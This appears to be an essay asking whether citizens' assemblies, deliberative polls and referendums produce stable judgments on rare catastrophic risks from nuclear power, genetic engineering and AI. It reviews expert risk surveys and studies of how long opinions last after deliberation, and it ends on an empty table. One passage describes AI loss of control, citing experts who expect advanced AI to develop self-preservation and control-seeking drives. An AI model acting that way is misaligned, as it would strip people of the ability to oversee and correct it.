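# Can deliberative democracy produce stable judgments about low-probability catastrophic technologies?

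## Small chances of catastrophe and the ways a public can deliberate

Deliberative democracy is a school of political thought, and now also a practice, in which collective decisions draw their authority from reasoned discussion among citizens as well as from votes. In its best-known form, the mini-public, organisers pick ordinary people wholly or partly by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a judgment. Governments and researchers have asked such groups to consider nuclear power, genetically modified crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Several countries have also held referendums on nuclear power or genetic engineering.

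These technologies have little in common as engineering, but each has led to a dispute over a harm that would be enormous and that many people consider unlikely. The dispute took a new form in October 2025, when the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, made public buy-in a condition for building AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Such buy-in means little unless public judgments about unlikely catastrophes are stable, so that the same people would give the same answer next month and a second panel would give the same answer today.

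### What makes a technology a tail-risk case

A tail risk is a very large harm that is commonly considered unlikely, so it lies in the thin far end (the tail) of the distribution of possible outcomes. The harm is often also hard to undo. Land around a wrecked reactor can stay closed for decades, and critics of genetic engineering fear organisms that spread in the wild and can't be recalled. The corresponding fear for AI is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think loss of control could lead to human extinction.

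Tail risks also have little or no track record. Insurers price car accidents from millions of past ones. Nuclear power has had a few severe accidents, including Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which provide some evidence but are too few to establish how often such accidents happen. Loss of control over AI on the scale that worries people has never happened, so estimates have to rest on theory, analogy and how systems behave in laboratories. With so little evidence, experts disagree, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and more data will not resolve their disagreement before someone has to decide.

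Most of the people at risk did not choose to be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts named AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because the danger falls on people other than those who can reduce it. This mismatch is a large part of the case for consulting the public.

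Even an unlikely danger can deserve attention, because most methods of weighing risks multiply the probability of a loss by its size. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, points out that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, although an event of low probability and very high severity can be just as worrying as a likely one.

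Some real figures help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. For the period to 2030 the median answer was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so:

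- slow progress: 0.0008 × 800 million = 640,000 expected deaths
- rapid progress: 0.01 × 800 million = 8 million expected deaths

"Expected" here means an average over all possible futures. In any single future, the toll from such an event is either zero or at least 800 million.

Now let a technology bring a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L*, in the same units, if it ends in catastrophe, and let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe. On average the gamble pays only if

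(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, the limit is a probability of 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The experts' slow-progress figure of 0.08% is just under that, and their rapid-progress figure of 1% is about ten times the limit. In ordinary speech both are "very unlikely", but they lead to opposite decisions, so a panel that says only "unlikely" has not given enough information to decide. People's answers about probabilities this small are also known to change with how the question is asked.

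There are defensible alternatives to multiplying a catastrophe's probability by its harm. Someone might refuse any gamble with humanity's survival, whatever the benefit, and so not need the calculation. Someone else might ignore all chances below some threshold, say one in a million, but would still have to judge whether a given danger falls below it.

### How low is the probability?

AI researchers disagree about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is low. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a personal guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI researcher Yann LeCun considers this much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10–20% and adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really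 just making a wild guess".

Surveys are a little more informative. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. The older benchmark is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They worded the question about extinction in three ways and gave each version to a different random subset of the researchers.

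| Who answered, and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities: for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | To 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity, slow progress | To 2030; to 2100 | 0.08%; 2% (medians) |
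| The same experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | To 2030; to 2100 | 1%; 10% (medians) |
| The same experts | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | No date, or 100 years | 5% or 10%, depending on wording (medians) |

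Much of the spread comes from differences among the events rather than among the experts. One severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, while the death of a tenth of humanity has no precedent in modern history. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85%. They overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but the calculation gives an idea of how broad the term "catastrophe" is in this study. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the definitions could push a risk across the 10% line.

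Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, because researchers who were asked the same question in 2023 still gave widely different estimates. The means in Grace and colleagues' survey, between 14% and 19%, are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been either more or less likely than others to respond.

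Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the source of the split in a survey of 111 AI experts. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and they consider talk of catastrophe overblown. Those in the other see sufficiently advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Because the two groups disagree about what the technology is, their disagreement is harder to resolve by averaging than a difference over one number. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about the concepts of AI safety research. Learning about the field may make people more concerned, but people who think it misguided also have little reason to read about it. The groups share some ground,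 since 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% called those risks overstated.

It is hard to brief a panel on AI neutrally, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Organisers who write "a small chance of catastrophe" in the briefing side with some experts against others, and so do those who write "a one in five chance".

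### How the three procedures work

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes joint recommendations. The fullest comparative account is Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, part of a 2020 OECD study. A two-stage lottery usually selects the members. Organisers first send invitations, typically 10,000 to 20,000, to a random sample of the population. They then draw members at random from those who accept, using quotas for characteristics such as age and sex so that the group matches the census. This second step, called stratification, corrects for differences in response rates between, for example, older and younger people. It does not correct for respondents' greater interest in the subject or greater trust in government unless organisers also stratify by attitude. Chwalisz, in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes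 for public decision making*, allows for that in some contexts, and a dispute about attitudes to the technology itself seems to be one of them.

The members then learn about the issue by reading briefing materials and by hearing and questioning experts, advocates and affected groups in person. Often they can also ask for more witnesses or information. Next they deliberate in small groups and plenary sessions, with facilitators whose job is to make sure that everyone speaks and that the group considers trade-offs. Finally they vote on recommendations, usually by majority, and publish a report, often with a minority report. In the OECD's outline of the process, the public authority then responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons. Chwalisz sets a minimum of four full days for the process and wants it run by a team independent of the commissioning authority, since whoever picks the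 witnesses can bias the result.

Česnulaitytė counted only six full assemblies, with an average of 90 members and nearly 19 days of meetings spread over eleven months. Smaller versions, often called citizens' juries, are far more common and average 34 members and about four days. Another small format, the consensus conference, averages only 16 people and has been used mainly for new technology, the environment and health. All of these formats are meant to show what a cross-section of the public can agree to recommend once it knows the subject.

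A deliberative poll produces a record of individual opinions, so participants don't have to agree or write a joint text. *The Academic debate*, by Fishkin and Luskin, describes it as a survey of a random sample before and after deliberation. Participants fill in the first questionnaire before studying the issue, then receive briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. According to CIVICUS's *Deliberative Polling*, an advisory committee checks these materials for balance and accuracy. The participants then gather, usually for a weekend, and organisers assign them at random to small groups with trained moderators. Each group prepares questions, which competing experts and politicians answer in a plenary session. At the end, participants fill in the questionnaire again in private. Some polls add a control group that answers the same questions at the same times without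 deliberating, which helps to separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news.

Deliberative polling is a response to what political scientists call rational ignorance. A single citizen has so little influence on policy that studying it is hardly worth the effort. An ordinary survey therefore picks up what Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". A deliberative poll is meant to estimate what the whole public would think if it had the time and the information. Because that informed public is hypothetical, the value of the estimate depends on how good the sample and the conditions were.

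In a referendum, the whole electorate can vote on a proposal, usually yes or no. A government, a parliament or a petition puts the proposal on the ballot, the responsible authority sets the wording, and the two sides campaign. The result may be binding or advisory, and some countries set a further requirement, such as a minimum turnout or a majority of regions. Voters are not chosen by lottery, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they hear both sides. Many will have encountered the issue only through the campaigns. A referendum establishes what the electorate chooses on a given day, and its result has more authority than the conclusions of any panel of 90 people.

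Some places have combined the two procedures because each lacks what the other has. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, with 100 randomly selected members, made recommendations on the constitution's abortion clause, and the government then called a referendum on the clause. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, an American format, about 22 citizens study a ballot measure for around four days and write a statement of key facts for voters.

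### The argument for letting the public decide

People who want deliberating citizens to settle disputes over dangerous technologies rely, openly or not, on an argument of roughly this shape:

1. Ordinary citizens who receive balanced information and have time to discuss it can weigh a small chance of a very large harm.
2. The judgment they reach is stable enough to act on.
3. That judgment speaks for the wider public, including everyone who took no part.
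4. Therefore it can license a technology or forbid it.

Each premise can fail on its own. Citizens might reason well and still change their minds within a year, or hold firm to a view that their neighbours, who never heard the evidence, reject. Referendums meet the third premise almost by definition but make the first harder to meet, while the reverse is true of mini-publics. Even together, the three premises are not enough to support the conclusion. A catastrophe would also affect other countries and future generations, so anyone who draws the conclusion has to explain why one public's consent is enough to expose people who had no vote.

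The next sections test these premises in turn, starting with the word "stable". People use it for several different properties of a judgment, and a judgment can have one without the others.

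## What makes a judgment stable, and how stability is measured

Imagine a government that asks a panel of 100 people, chosen by lot, whether to allow a new kind of nuclear reactor. Engineers put the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 1,000 for each year of operation, and the reactor would run for 30 years. After four days of hearings, 60 members vote yes and 40 vote no. Someone who calls that result stable could mean any of five things:

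- Persistence: the same 100 people would give the same answers months later.
- Invariance to wording: they would have given the same answers if the briefing had put the danger at "about 3% over the reactor's life", which is the same risk (1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03).
- Robustness to argument: the vote would survive good arguments and evidence that the panel has not yet heard.
- Agreement between panels: another 100 people, chosen in the same way and given the same question, would reach the same answer.
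- Durability of the decision: the permission that follows the vote would survive later accidents, elections and referendums.

A judgment can be stable in one sense but not in another. Members who voted yes because a risk of "1 in 1,000 per year" sounded small may vote yes again every year, though they would have voted no if the same risk had been described as "3% over 30 years". Two panels that hear the same one-sided witnesses can agree with each other until a competent critic changes both their minds. Members may hold their view for decades while a new government cancels a reactor they approved. Japan and South Korea both changed course on nuclear power after holding deliberative polls about it. A reactor may also keep running long after most of the panel has turned against it, because the country has already paid for it.

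Each property also needs its own test. Only follow-up surveys can establish persistence. Researchers test invariance by giving different wordings to random halves of a sample, and they need to convene more than one panel to test agreement. They can observe durability only over years of politics. Robustness is the hardest to test because no one can list the arguments people have yet to make.

### Counting who moved

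Suppose the organisers question the 100 members again a year later. Fifteen people who had voted yes now say no, and 15 who had voted no now say yes, so the total is still 60 to 40. Net change, the movement of the group average, is 0, while gross change, the share of individuals who moved in either direction, is 30%. If all 40 opponents and 40 of the supporters had switched sides, gross change would be 80% and net change would still be 0.

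Zero net change is reassuring if a government only wants to know what most people prefer. But the 30% figure casts doubt on any claim that citizens have thought the matter through, because the total may be steady even though individual views are unsettled.

Even without deliberation, a group's average answer often changes little while many of its members change theirs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used an American survey in which 3,712 people said in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The average barely moved, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale, yet 41% of the people chose a different answer the second time. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people probably had good reason to change their minds.

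The fullest figures for deliberative polls come from *Deliberative Distortions?*, in which Luskin, Sood and colleagues pooled 21 polls with 5,736 participants. They scored every opinion from 0 to 1 and measured gross change by how far the average person moved, rather than by how many people moved. The average opinion on an issue shifted by 0.092 and the average individual by 0.203. On a five-point agree–disagree scale, numbers close to these would result if 20% of a sample went from neutral to "agree", another 20% from neutral to "strongly agree", and 24% from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Nearly two-thirds of the sample would have changed their answers, but the average would have moved by less than half a step.

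### Separating real change from noise

Some of the 30 people who switched sides on the reactor question will not really have changed their minds. People misread questions, and those near the middle of a scale may answer on either side of it. The human respondents in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and in 8.1% of cases the two answers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. If the reactor question were equally noisy, about 8 of the 100 members would switch sides within ten days from noise alone.

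Judgments are probably less stable on contested questions, which are the kind governments convene panels to consider. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants judged hundreds of moral scenarios, a few of which came up repeatedly. Only 5 of 52 people answered every repeated scenario the same way each time. Participants were consistent on scenarios where almost everyone agreed, but not on controversial ones.

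Two surveys cannot separate noise from change. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) explains that the correlation between people's answers at two dates is the product of the question's reliability (how little noise it picks up) and the true stability of the opinion. A correlation of 0.6 could therefore come from a noisy question, a changing opinion, or both. A third survey helps because noise lowers every correlation equally, while real change accumulates. For example, if the correlation is 0.6 between neighbouring surveys and 0.5 between the first and the last, and the question is equally reliable each time, its reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72. The true stability between neighbouring surveys is then 0.6 / 0.72 = 0.83, so most of the apparent movement is noise.

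Some deliberative polls include a control group, which is another way to separate the effects of deliberation from noise. The control group's answers contain the same noise, so any extra change among the deliberators comes from the deliberation.

### Reshuffling in two large deliberative polls

Gross change misses one more distinction. If everyone becomes two points more favourable to the reactor, everyone has moved, but the keenest supporters are still the keenest. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures whether people have changed places. Take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who was more favourable before is still the more favourable afterwards. Then

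tau = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in reversed order).

Kendall's tau equals 1 if the order of the participants' ratings stays the same, 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old, and −1 if the order is reversed. Suppose four people rate the reactor 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 before deliberating, and 5, 3, 7 and 9 afterwards. Of the six possible pairs of people, five keep their order and one, the pair that began at 2 and 4, swaps, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

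Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, applied the measure to two online deliberative polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, covered 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, covered four. Organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to serve as controls. The deliberators went through the usual steps online, in up to four sessions with an automated moderator. The controls only filled in the two questionnaires.

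| | 2022 poll | 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberators / controls | 6,342 / 6,101 | 1,529 / 1,094 |
| Opinion questions, on a 0–10 scale | 71 | 44 |
| Median tau, deliberators | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median tau, controls | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions on which deliberators reshuffled more | 69 | 41 |

Goyal and colleagues rightly stress that deliberation reshuffled opinions on nearly every question, but opinions reshuffled almost as much in the control group, whose members read nothing and met nobody. The controls' tau of 0.296 means that about 35% of pairs of people swapped places, compared with 38% among the deliberators, whose tau was 0.248. Both shares are somewhat inflated, because many people give the same whole-number answer and the study breaks those ties at random. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore credit deliberation with reshuffling that mostly happens without it.

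The same goes for consensus. The controls' answers drew closer together on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 43 of the 44 in 2023, apparently just because they were asked twice. Among the deliberators, disagreement grew on 28 questions in 2022 and on 4 in 2023. Without a control group, an organiser would easily mistake the effect of a second questionnaire for agreement produced by deliberation.

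The extra reshuffling that lowered tau could mean that people reconsidered, as Goyal and colleagues believe, or that the sessions merely confused them. Another survey some months later would help distinguish the two, since a considered new opinion should last longer than confusion. The analysis also excludes anyone who answered "no opinion" in either questionnaire, so it misses people who formed a view for the first time.

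### When a judgment ought to change

Panel members can change their verdict for good reason. Suppose most of the reactor panel thinks a severe accident would be 20 times as bad as the reactor is good. By the rule in the previous section, they should accept any risk below 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the 3% lifetime risk is acceptable. Then inspectors find a flaw that triples the yearly risk to 3 in 1,000, which raises the lifetime risk to about 8.6%. Members who now switch to no are applying the same standard to new evidence. Members with the same values who still vote yes are more persistent, but the size of the risk apparently never had much effect on their vote. A government can't learn anything about the danger from a judgment that no evidence could change.

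The way a person gets from evidence to a verdict, then, should hold steady. Drift is a change in verdict that doesn't come from the evidence, as when a member forgets what the witnesses said, goes along with louder neighbours, or answers in a bad mood.

An opinion can also look firm because nobody has yet raised an obvious objection. The veteran pollster Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, recalls 17 polls that put average support for President Clinton's health plan at 71%. When interviewers pressed people about costs and inconveniences, support fell to 34%. Yankelovich calls untested views "raw opinion" and contrasts them with "public judgment", which people reach by facing the consequences of what they want. Either kind can show 70% support in a survey. He warned in CNN Money (1992) that strong feelings don't show that people have reached public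 judgment, and that reaching it on a complex issue takes at least ten years. If he is right, a four-day panel has very little time for the task. He also thinks that information plays only a minor part in the process, which challenges any format built around briefings.

Luskin and colleagues define robustness more precisely. A person's "full-consideration" attitude is the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and good deliberation brings people closer to it. Because this attitude can't be observed, Luskin and colleagues looked for signs that social pressure had changed opinions instead, using 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. Opinions within the group became more alike in 59.5% of cases and more extreme in 45.4%, and groups moved towards the views of their richer, better-educated or male members slightly less than half the time. They conclude that participants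 were mostly weighing the merits. The figures are evidence against strong conformity, but random drift wouldn't produce a strong pattern either.

Transcripts provide slightly better evidence of people's reasons. Goyal and colleagues also studied a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges, linking what people said in each room to how opinions there changed. Opinion shifted towards a proposal in rooms where people voiced more support for it, and the link was stronger where speakers justified their positions. Novel points made no detectable difference. This looks like persuasion by reasons, but the scoring counted "examples or anecdotes" as justification. Anecdotes are a poor guide to a tail risk, because there are none about a catastrophe that has never happened.

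A group can even be consistent for a bad reason. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries on similar cases and changed everyone's pseudonym so that members didn't know they had met before. The experiment had 1,403 participants, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Juries were as consistent as individuals, but partly because whichever view had the majority at the start hardened each time. Reconvening the same people also doesn't test whether different people would have reached the same verdict.

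### How far chance can carry a panel

Even if nobody on a panel ever changed their mind, another panel might answer differently, because it would contain other people. For a random sample of *n* people from a population in which a share *p* says yes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 60% of the population in favour of the reactor, this gives:

| Panel size | Margin | Likely range of yes votes | Chance of no yes majority | Gap that chance can open between two panels |
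|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | 45–75% | 13% | 21 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | 53–67% | 0.3% | 10 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | 56–64% | under 0.001% | 6 points |

The row for 40 is the realistic one, because the median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 members and three-quarters have fewer than 78 (Spada and Peixoto, 2025, *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*). Two panels of 40 from this population would fail to reach the same majority verdict nearly one time in four. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, prove for a broad class of decisions that the panel size needed grows with the square of the precision wanted, so halving the error takes about four times as many people. The size needed does not depend on the country's population, so a panel of 500 is as precise in Iceland as in India.

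These margins assume that members answer independently, as people do in a survey, but panel members are meant to influence one another, and one persuasive speaker can sway a whole table. If 200 people deliberate in 20 groups of ten, and a tenth of the variation in their final opinions comes from which group they sat in, the usual correction for clustered samples multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The 200 people then give about as much precision as 105 independent respondents, and the margin grows from 7 points to more than 9. An assembly that deliberates and votes as a single body is a single cluster, so its votes give no information about how another assembly would have voted.

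Spada and Peixoto's remedy is to recruit one large representative sample, divide it at random into several independent panels and combine the results. They know of no one who has tried this, and they warn that it would suit simple questions better than questions for which each panel drafts its own options. In *Multiple Juries*, Poama and Bloks also favour several juries over one large jury, partly because its members can leave the work to others.

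Adding more people or more panels does not correct the bias from self-selection. In the OECD data, the median share of invited people who agree to take part is 4%. Suppose the population splits evenly on the reactor, and 5% of supporters but only 3% of opponents accept the invitation. Overall acceptance is then 4%, and 62.5% of the volunteers are supporters, whether the organisers seat 40 of them or 4,000. Panels drawn from those volunteers will lean the same way, so they may agree closely with each other and all be wrong about the public. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) treats stratifying by age and education as a lottery among the panels that meet the quotas. Stratifying removes the lean only to the extent that support for reactors correlates with those traits.

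### Reversible and irreversible choices

Few real judgments will score well on all five counts, and how much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the choice. For example, a government might grant a one-year licence for a small test reactor that it can shut within a week and dismantle cheaply. The judgment behind the licence should persist for about a year, and it should not depend so heavily on wording or on who was selected to take part that the result is effectively random. Robustness is less urgent, because people can still act on a good argument that emerges in month six. Great durability would be a drawback, since the value of a trial lies in being able to stop it.

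For an organism that nobody could recall from the wild, or an AI system over which nobody could regain control, the order of importance changes. Robustness to argument comes first, because even the best objection is useless after the release. Invariance to wording and agreement between panels follow closely. Without them, a permanent decision could depend on whether the briefing says "3%" or "1 in 1,000 a year", or on which people the lottery selects for the panel. Persistence matters too, since people who come to regret their consent cannot withdraw it, but a government can at least ask twice, some months apart, before it acts.

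Permitting such a technology is harder to reverse than banning it. Once someone has acted on the permission, its effects last whatever the public later thinks, whereas a ban lasts only if every later government keeps it. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new government lifts the ban, the ban has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 years (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But a ban is not automatically the safe option, because delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to people who die waiting for a treatment that the technology would have made possible.

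## Whether opinions formed in deliberation last

A government that plans to ask a panel twice before a permanent decision needs to know how often the second answer will differ from the first. Most deliberative events end with a questionnaire on the last afternoon, and the organisers never contact the participants again. A few research teams did follow up, between two and fourteen months later, and their results range from almost complete reversion to almost none.

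### America in One Room

The best-documented case is "America in One Room", which brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They deliberated on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people from the same national survey panel answered essentially the same questionnaires without deliberating. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the participants through the 2020 presidential election.

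On 26 of the proposals, the two parties started at opposite extremes. At least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most other members of each party who had a view leaned toward their party's end. By Sunday, the party averages had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26, while the control group hardly moved. Republicans shifted by as much as 40 percentage points on the harshest immigration proposals, and Democrats shifted as much on the most ambitious redistribution plans.

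In July 2020, ten months later, the researchers asked the policy questions again. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarised proposals into one score, from 0 for the most liberal to 10 for the most conservative, and found that the scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. The scores still differed significantly from the first survey, but that difference seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with controls over the same ten months. The team wrote on PolicyEd, an educational website, that feelings about the other party had mostly reverted too. Opinions on a single proposal could still have changed lastingly without the change showing in the average.

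Political engagement did last. Participants followed the campaign more closely than controls did and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This difference had not appeared by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned this later, on their own. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points among controls.

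Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a "civic awakening", strongest among people with middling views who had paid little attention to politics. They checked that dropouts had not made the two groups less alike. But their explanation covers only part of the result. A 24-point difference in the margin would appear if about 12 more in every 100 participants had chosen Biden over Trump. In the team's analysis, the change in policy opinions over the weekend accounts for about 2 of those 12, or about 6 points among people with middling views.

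More importantly for persistence, they also found that policy opinions predicted votes better among participants than among controls. This advantage was largest for the opinions participants held in July 2020 and smallest for those they held as they left Dallas. That may be only because July was closer to the election, but participants do seem to have voted on the opinions they had gone back to.

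### Nuclear power in Idaho

None of those 47 proposals is known for a small chance of catastrophe. *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) is the closest thing to a follow-up on a tail-risk technology. Hall, Wilson and Newman held a one-day event on five energy options in Boise in April 2009. Sixty-one people attended, and interviewers reached 44 of them by telephone eight to ten months later.

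On a scale from −5 to +5, average support for nuclear power fell from 1.8 to 1.1 during the event. It was the only option whose average changed significantly that day. The 40 people who rated it again by telephone months later gave it an average of 1.2, the same as they had at the end of the event.

Individual answers were less settled. Hall and colleagues counted a change as substantive if someone moved between support, opposition and neutrality. On nuclear power, 21% of participants made such a change during the event and 12.5% in the months after it. Opinions on fossil fuels changed most, with 29% of participants changing during the event and 39% afterward. Hall and colleagues conclude from such figures that taking part did not make opinions more stable.

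Some of this movement must be noise. On nuclear power, 8.2% of people switched sides during the event and 7.5% afterwards, close to the 8.1% who switched in the ten-day retest described in the previous section. The scales differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but the Idaho reversals are not good evidence that many people changed their minds about nuclear power twice.

It is also uncertain whether the event caused the lasting fall. The researchers had assigned some volunteers to control groups but left them out of this analysis, so support for nuclear power may have fallen across Idaho that year. The participants were also unusual. Of those who returned the first survey, 79% were men, and 21 of the 61 people at the event had studied or worked in energy or a related industry. Eleven interviewees said they had learned nothing new, and about twenty had learned something without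 changing their preferences. People who arrive with firm views will probably still hold them months later, whatever happens at the event. The researchers asked how much people favoured nuclear power, so the answers can't show whether anyone's judgment of the accident risk lasted.

Other follow-up studies are relevant but do not show whether opinions about low-probability catastrophic technologies last. In 2021 the team behind "America in One Room" ran an online deliberation on climate and energy with 962 participants and 661 controls, in which Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear plants. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that climate change still weighed more heavily in participants' voting preferences a year later, but does not report whether the new opinion of nuclear power had lasted. An experiment with a film about genomic science found no change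 in attitudes, so there was none to follow up. Hall and colleagues also cite a one-day Irish event on a waste incinerator, where opinion swung strongly against the plan but had moved back towards its starting point nine months later. An incinerator, however, is a local hazard and unlikely to be catastrophic.

The follow-up studies have barely covered AI. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes" among more than 400 young Americans who deliberated in July 2024, but their AI topic was social media moderation. None of the follow-ups asked about losing control of an AI system or about an organism that could not be recalled once released.

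### Follow-ups in Europe and Canada

The remaining evidence about persistence therefore comes from ordinary policy questions. Opinions held up fairly well in Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll of 348 people from across the European Union in May 2009. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared the participants with 729 controls. One question asked people to place themselves on a scale from protecting economic growth (0) to combating climate change even at the economy's expense (10). The participants' average was 5.87 in April, 6.29 on arrival, 6.65 at the end of the poll and 6.32 in August.

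More than half of the rise came before the sessions began, perhaps because participants had started reading in preparation. In August they were still 0.45 points above their April average, but the control group had risen by 0.24, so the event accounts for only about 0.2 points. Sanders estimates the effect at 0.37 after adjusting for age, education, ideology and other traits. Participants' tolerance of immigration kept rising after they went home.

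Much less of the change in opinion lasted in Kaposvár, Hungary, where 108 residents spent a weekend in June 2008 discussing unemployment and European integration. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, interviewed 90 of them fourteen months later, along with 96 people who had shown interest but not attended. Opinion had shifted on half of the 20 questions by the end of the weekend. The share who thought the government must provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17%, but had risen to 43% by the later interviews. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then fell to 59%.

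The Hungarian results also show how easily a follow-up without controls can mislead. Participants' support for more government spending, even if it meant higher taxes, rose from 28% to 34% and then to 42%, but the controls' support also rose when the financial crisis reached Hungary. On opening up the market, participants ended roughly where they had begun, while the controls turned against it over the same year. Without the controls, the spending result would have looked like a lasting effect of deliberation, and the market result like no effect.

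Lengyel and colleagues report that the weekend made a lasting difference on two questions, one about the open market and one about the share of taxes the EU should redistribute. They used a 10% significance threshold, at which about two of 20 questions would show an effect by chance. The tax result passes a much stricter test, so it may be real. The researchers consider the lack of a general lasting effect their most important finding.

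The evidence from Denmark is less clear. In August 2000, a few weeks before the Danish referendum on the euro, 364 Danes met for a weekend to discuss the currency. Hansen and Normann Andersen (2007), in *How deliberation makes better citizens*, found considerable changes of opinion. According to Hall and colleagues, between 7% and 28% of participants reversed their views, depending on the question, and changes were larger three months later than straight after the event. Those months included the end of the campaign and the vote. Hansen and Normann Andersen also reported some drift back towards initial positions. These findings can both be true because the larger changes are gross and the drift back is net.

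The longest deliberation took place in Edmonton, Canada, where a panel met for 42 hours over six Saturdays in 2012 to write recommendations for the city council on energy and climate policy. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) reports how members' opinions changed during the panel and over the next six months. On a four-point scale, support for promoting renewable energy fell from 3.69 to 3.40 during the panel and was 3.37 six months later. Support for energy-efficient travel fell from 3.57 to 3.29, and then to 3.22. Opinion on three other policies never changed significantly.

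Both changes were therefore stable, but they were from very strong support to strong support, and the evidence comes from fewer than 50 people. Boulianne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the whole city had become less enthusiastic, because their only comparison group was a poll of city residents at the time of the follow-up.

| Event | Time together | Deliberators | Follow-up after | Comparison group | What became of the new opinions |
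|---|---|---|---|---|---|
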